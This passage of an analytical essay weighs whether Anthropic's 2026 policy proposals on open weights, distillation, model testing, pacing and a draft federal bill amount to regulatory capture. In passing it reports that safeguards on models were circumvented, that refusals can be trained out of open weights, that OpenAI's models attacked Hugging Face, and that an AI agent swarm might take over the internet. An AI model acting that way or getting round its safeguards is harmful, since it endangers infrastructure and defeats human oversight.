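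The count confirms that Anthropic talks about danger far more than its main rival does. It can't show whether the warnings were true or whether they influenced the officials who wrote the order. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months earlier, gave a different explanation for the order. He said that trusted partners had pointed out ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had downplayed them, so the government acted reluctantly.

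If the warnings were a plan to shut out open models, the plan failed badly. The order took away Anthropic's best products days after the company had filed to go public. Palazzolo reported in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built on Fable 5 felt let down and were considering open models more seriously, since a government can't easily switch those off. But a plan can backfire, so the result doesn't show what Anthropic intended.

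LeCun also condemned the order, telling the audience at VivaTech that it was like banning the printing press. He held to his position even though it meant defending a company he had attacked for years.

### The letter that Anthropic did not sign

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat leading American models in some coding tests at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on July 27. Officials in Washington began discussing restrictions on Chinese open models.

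Technology companies answered on July 24 with an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signers argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced AI cheaply and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They admit that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them once released and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that outsiders can examine open models for faults.

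Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first 25 signers. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 companies in the end. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Sacks said the whole industry "save for Anthropic" had come out for open source.

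The signers also had financial interests. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that models run on. The startup investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also signed, and many startups would pay more for AI if cheap open models disappeared.

It is hard to see OpenAI's signature as a change of position. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both labs warning policymakers about powerful open models. That same week Dean Ball, who led policy at OpenAI, wrote that the government would not ban Chinese models but would have agencies create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for their users. Weber and Renbarger were unsure whether he was predicting this or recommending it. Anthropic took most of the blame for a position that OpenAI, its biggest rival, had largely shared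 until that weekend.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which costs much less than training from scratch. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them. Anthropic grants that distillation is a legitimate technique and that labs use it on their own models. It objects to the fraud and argues that copied models lose Claude's safeguards and help China get around American limits on chip exports.

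The government took up the complaint in July. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation, according to TechRadar.

Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, sided with Moonshot against his own administration's threats. American companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had built products on an earlier Kimi model. Sacks said on a podcast that treating such models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

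Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, made this argument more carefully. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he allows that Anthropic may have started with a genuine business concern. But he calls the campaign regulatory capture because "the only solutions on the table massively benefit the organizations pushing for it". He complains that Anthropic has published little technical evidence, and he asks why a company with such powerful AI can't secure its own service. He thinks Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models in the United States.

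Lambert had explained the technical side in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Nearly everyone distills: Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" done so with OpenAI's models, and Lambert says his own institute's Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed ones. He argues that some Chinese labs did wrong by faking identities and jailbreaking the service, and that people should call this jailbreaking or abuse, not distillation. He doubts that penalties would stop those labs and fears that a hasty, vague law would frighten off academics and small companies that have done nothing wrong.

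Lambert is right about who would benefit. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open competitors then distill and sell cheaply. The labs' terms of service also generally forbid customers, Chinese or not, from using outputs to build competing models. But benefit alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A company that catches people using thousands of fake accounts would complain even if it didn't want to shut down anyone else's business. The letter's signers also accept that unlawful copying from closed models calls for "targeted" legal remedies.

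Much therefore depends on the remedy. Penalties for fraudulent accounts would not harm honest open developers, but sanctions that made every Kimi model risky to use would hurt Cursor and help Anthropic. Anthropic has not said clearly enough how severe a remedy it would support.

### Amodei's reply and his testimony of 2023

Amodei answered his critics on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. Such a ban would bind law-abiding American businesses, but it would not stop criminals or the Chinese army.

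He also thinks the United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop chip smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He supports requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense against it would take years even in the best case.

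LeCun was not persuaded. On November 22, 2026, days after Anthropic went public, he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" since GPT-2. He added that Amodei wanted to "stay in control", and he called the effective altruism movement, which he says "basically owns Anthropic", a "messianic cult". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the posts.

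It is fair to call OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was a research executive, held back the full language model for fear that people would use it to flood the internet with fake news. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a model half the size, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But Amodei was giving such warnings two years before Anthropic existed, which suggests worry at least as much as a plan to protect the company.

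LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 25, 2023. Amodei told the senators that a company that controls its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change the model's behavior. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands," and he warned that this could lead somewhere very dangerous. He gives the same reason for concern in his 2026 post, and he does not ask for a ban in the disputed passage, so the testimony is consistent with his denial. But senators who hear that a practice is very dangerous may think of a ban on their own, and a developer could not lawfully release a model that failed a mandatory test.

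LeCun's accusations are also hard to reconcile. In April he attributed the Mythos warnings to self-delusion, and in October he called Amodei "completely deluded". By November he was accusing Amodei of exaggerating on purpose. In Andreessen's terms, LeCun has cast him as both Baptist and bootlegger. The accusations are consistent only if Amodei sincerely believes that AI is dangerous and that he should be among the few who control it. LeCun came close to saying this at VivaTech, where he complained of a "superiority complex" among people who think that only a few can be trusted with AI. That is a serious charge, but it differs from accusing Amodei of inventing dangers to protect sales.

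### How a neutral test could favor closed models

Amodei's testing requirement would apply to both open and closed models, but it could be much harder for open ones to meet. For example, two developers might submit equally capable models, one open and one closed, for a test of whether a model can give an amateur real help in making a dangerous virus. The closed model's developer trains it to refuse, filters requests on its own servers and bans suspicious users. If somebody gets around these safeguards after release, the developer can fix or withdraw the model.

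The developer of an open model can also train it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so a competent tester would have to judge the model by what it can do without its safeguards. The open model would then fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. For any model capable enough to fail without its safeguards, the test would amount to a ban on open release, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

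Lambert expects delays to do further damage. He thinks government reviews will be slower for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their makers lobby better.

The reply to this argument is that the added risk is real. If releasing a particular model would let many people make a virus, the developer's inability to prevent it is a good reason to stop the release, regardless of the effect on Anthropic's sales. Amodei also wants tests to measure the risk instead of assuming it, and he mentions research on making open weights safer. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. In August he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

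This answer is convincing for biological weapons, where the damage could spread long before anyone had a vaccine. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did. A fair test would also judge closed models by how well their safeguards work in practice, since open models add less risk if those safeguards are weak. Lambert points out that outsiders got into Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting access to it, and the government's stated reason for the June order was that users could get around the safeguards.

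The exemption protects open models only while they remain well behind the frontier. Kimi K3 alarmed the American labs because it was cheap and close to the frontier, and the test would apply to a model that close.

Chinese developers are a further difficulty, because an American law can't make Moonshot submit its models for testing before releasing them in Beijing. If American businesses could still use an untested Kimi model, the rule would hold back only the American developers of open models. Barring businesses from using it would create the ban that Amodei says would protect his company without stopping bad actors. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to some of it because it also fears biological weapons.

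## Anthropic's 2026 proposals for federal law

Before June 2026, Anthropic mainly asked governments to make AI companies disclose what they were doing. It then asked Congress for a law that would let officials stop a company from releasing a model. Officials with that power could keep a competitor out of the market, so the proposal gave critics better grounds for the capture charge than SB 53 had.

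### The June proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that disclosure was the right thing to ask for while nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take. An early law, he says, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview ended that period by showing that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. Labs would also have to guard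 their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Amodei wanted the blocking power to cover only those four dangers, with protection against political favoritism. Within days, the Trump administration's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed what officials could do without such limits. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted existing state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

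Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted "to lock in its own dominance". The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation, comparing regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could get through. The comparison works for cost but not for safety, because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so regulators can rely on much of what they learned from the original's trials. A cheap copy of an AI model may lack the original's safeguards, so somebody would have to test it separately.

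### "A DMV for AI"

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account was secondhand, though Fortune notes that Sacks complained Amodei never addressed the claim himself.

Amodei addressed the charge of regulatory capture in a long post on X. He wrote that libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to think all regulation leads to capture, while people elsewhere see regulation as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain. He claimed that Anthropic's proposals favor smaller competitors, pointing out that many of the rules it had backed exempted companies below a certain revenue or training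 budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models take so much computing to train and run.

Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage because it would not adopt the same constraints. In his view, Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while his own side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

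Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains probably find it easier than family businesses to comply with the rules. But restaurants are an easy case, because an inspector can check a kitchen in an afternoon. Nobody yet knows how long a reliable test for loss of control would take.

A long wait would hurt a startup with one product more than it would hurt Anthropic, which could keep selling its existing models. But a startup below the threshold would not have to wait, and could win customers while the frontier labs did. So whether Sacks or Amodei is right about small firms depends heavily on where Congress puts the threshold.

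### Where to put the threshold

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours, and costs about $14 million. A company with 3,200 chips could finish it in roughly 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million and need 32,000 chips to finish in the same time. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

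Amodei's June essay does not give a compute threshold. SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, and few startups can spend the $140 million that a training run of that size costs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so a lower American threshold is plausible. Far more startups could raise the $14 million for a run of that size. If Congress chose 10^25 FLOP and gave small companies no exemption, Sacks's complaint about startups would be justified.

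A testing law that copied SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would have spared the startups, but it would also have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's models with less compute than that. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

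Any fixed number would also soon be out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $16 million in two years. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would miss models as dangerous as the ones Congress had in mind. If Congress kept lowering the threshold to catch them, the law would soon cover startups.

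Congress could add a revenue exemption like the one in SB 53, which would protect startups wherever Congress set the compute threshold. But a small company could then release a dangerous model without testing it. Alternatively, every new model could get a quick automated screening, and only those that score high would get the long tests. That would cost a startup little, but whoever designed the screening would decide which companies had to wait for the long tests, and the frontier labs know the most about designing such screenings.

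### The slowdown and antitrust law

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the frontier labs to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

He wanted outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, to work inside each lab with the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to make the other labs do the same. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and he wanted their governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states.

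An agreement between labs to improve their products more slowly might be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he suggested the government mediate and grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption.

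Sacks responded on September 13 by telling the two labs to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that because they were the frontier, they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, the law under which injured people can sue a manufacturer.

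Some writers who favor regulation also distrust the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

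Anthropic's lead matters because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but the leader keeps its lead if they all slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies outside the agreement, such as Moonshot, would still catch up, so the slowdown would protect its members for long only if a law also held outsiders back, as a strict approval process might. Sacks therefore had good reason to object to the waiver and the approval process together.

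Sacks's alternative is weaker, because labs that agreed not to build superintelligence would invite more lawsuits like the one filed in September. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the company's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They cited Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

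Product liability would not fill the gap either, because courts award damages after somebody is harmed, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. A legal speed limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company could obey the law without making an agreement with its competitors.

Sacks also questioned whether METR was independent of Anthropic. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Under the terms Anthropic described in *An update on independent evaluators*, it can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto a report. That is a real safeguard, but the arrangement is voluntary, so METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be harder to influence.

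### The draft bill of October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own. A spokesperson said it represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft differs from the June proposals in several ways.

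| | Anthropic's proposals in June | Anthropic's draft bill in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
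| Who can block it | The government | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| State laws on frontier AI | Remain unless the federal law is at least as rigorous | No longer apply |

Each lab would choose its own evaluator and could pay it, provided the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

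The department would then have to prove its case in court. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

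The draft would override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though states could keep their child safety laws. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

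Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They circulated an early version in June, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described that month. They introduced the bill in July. Like Anthropic's draft, it would override state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards for evaluators and requires them to hold licenses. Hashim finds Anthropic's draft better on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

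This draft contains very little of Sacks's "DMV". Developers could release a new model without waiting for official approval, and the government could stop it only by winning in court. Self-certified evaluators competing on price would probably not cost a startup much either, so the draft would be a poor way to keep competitors out. It would help Anthropic by removing state laws and by making it harder for officials to block its models. If Congress passed it and the public ended up less safe, that would be closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

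The word "imminent" could also make the power hard to use. In September, Amodei had put the danger of a swarm taking over the internet 6 to 12 months away. A judge might well decide that a danger that far away was not imminent, even if Amodei was right.

### Mowshowitz's criticism and Cimino's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, thought Anthropic was protecting itself. In a passage that Hashim quotes, he wrote that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

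Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X that a few congressional offices had wanted to see how Anthropic's ideas would look as a bill. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply and answers it point by point. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody opens a negotiation with an ideal bill, but he thought that offering this one as a starting point showed how weak a law Anthropic would settle for.

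Cimino said Anthropic still believed Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved state liability law, which answers part of Sacks's complaint about product liability.

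Cimino defended the court procedure as protection against abuse and compared it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer gets notice. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterward, since some mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. The government had already done this to Fable 5 without a proper procedure, and he thought a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge would be better for everybody.

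Cimino also said that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came straight from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. The numbers do match SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft would make the government prove a risk of that size before a court could stop a model, so the same thresholds give the draft a narrower reach than California's law.

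After the order against Fable 5, Anthropic had good reason to fear that officials would act arbitrarily. That fear explains the court procedure, but not why the draft let evaluators certify themselves when Amodei had asked in June for the government to authorize and inspect them. Political compromise is not a good explanation either, because members of both parties had already backed a stricter bill.

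### The November principles

Amodei (2026) published a new outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the labs. He also wants limits on the speed of AI development, to stop AI from improving itself without human control and to give safety work time to keep up. He says Anthropic has begun to follow these principles voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he revealed the company had delayed training.

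A legal speed limit would hurt Anthropic far more than SB 53 does, because it would restrict the work that keeps the company ahead. It would also restrict Anthropic's closest rivals, so Karpf's concern about a leader who asks everyone to slow down still applies.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the outline a step in the right direction but wants much more. Lifland, who works at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, even though one that covered every lab would preserve Anthropic's lead at least as well as his own plan would.
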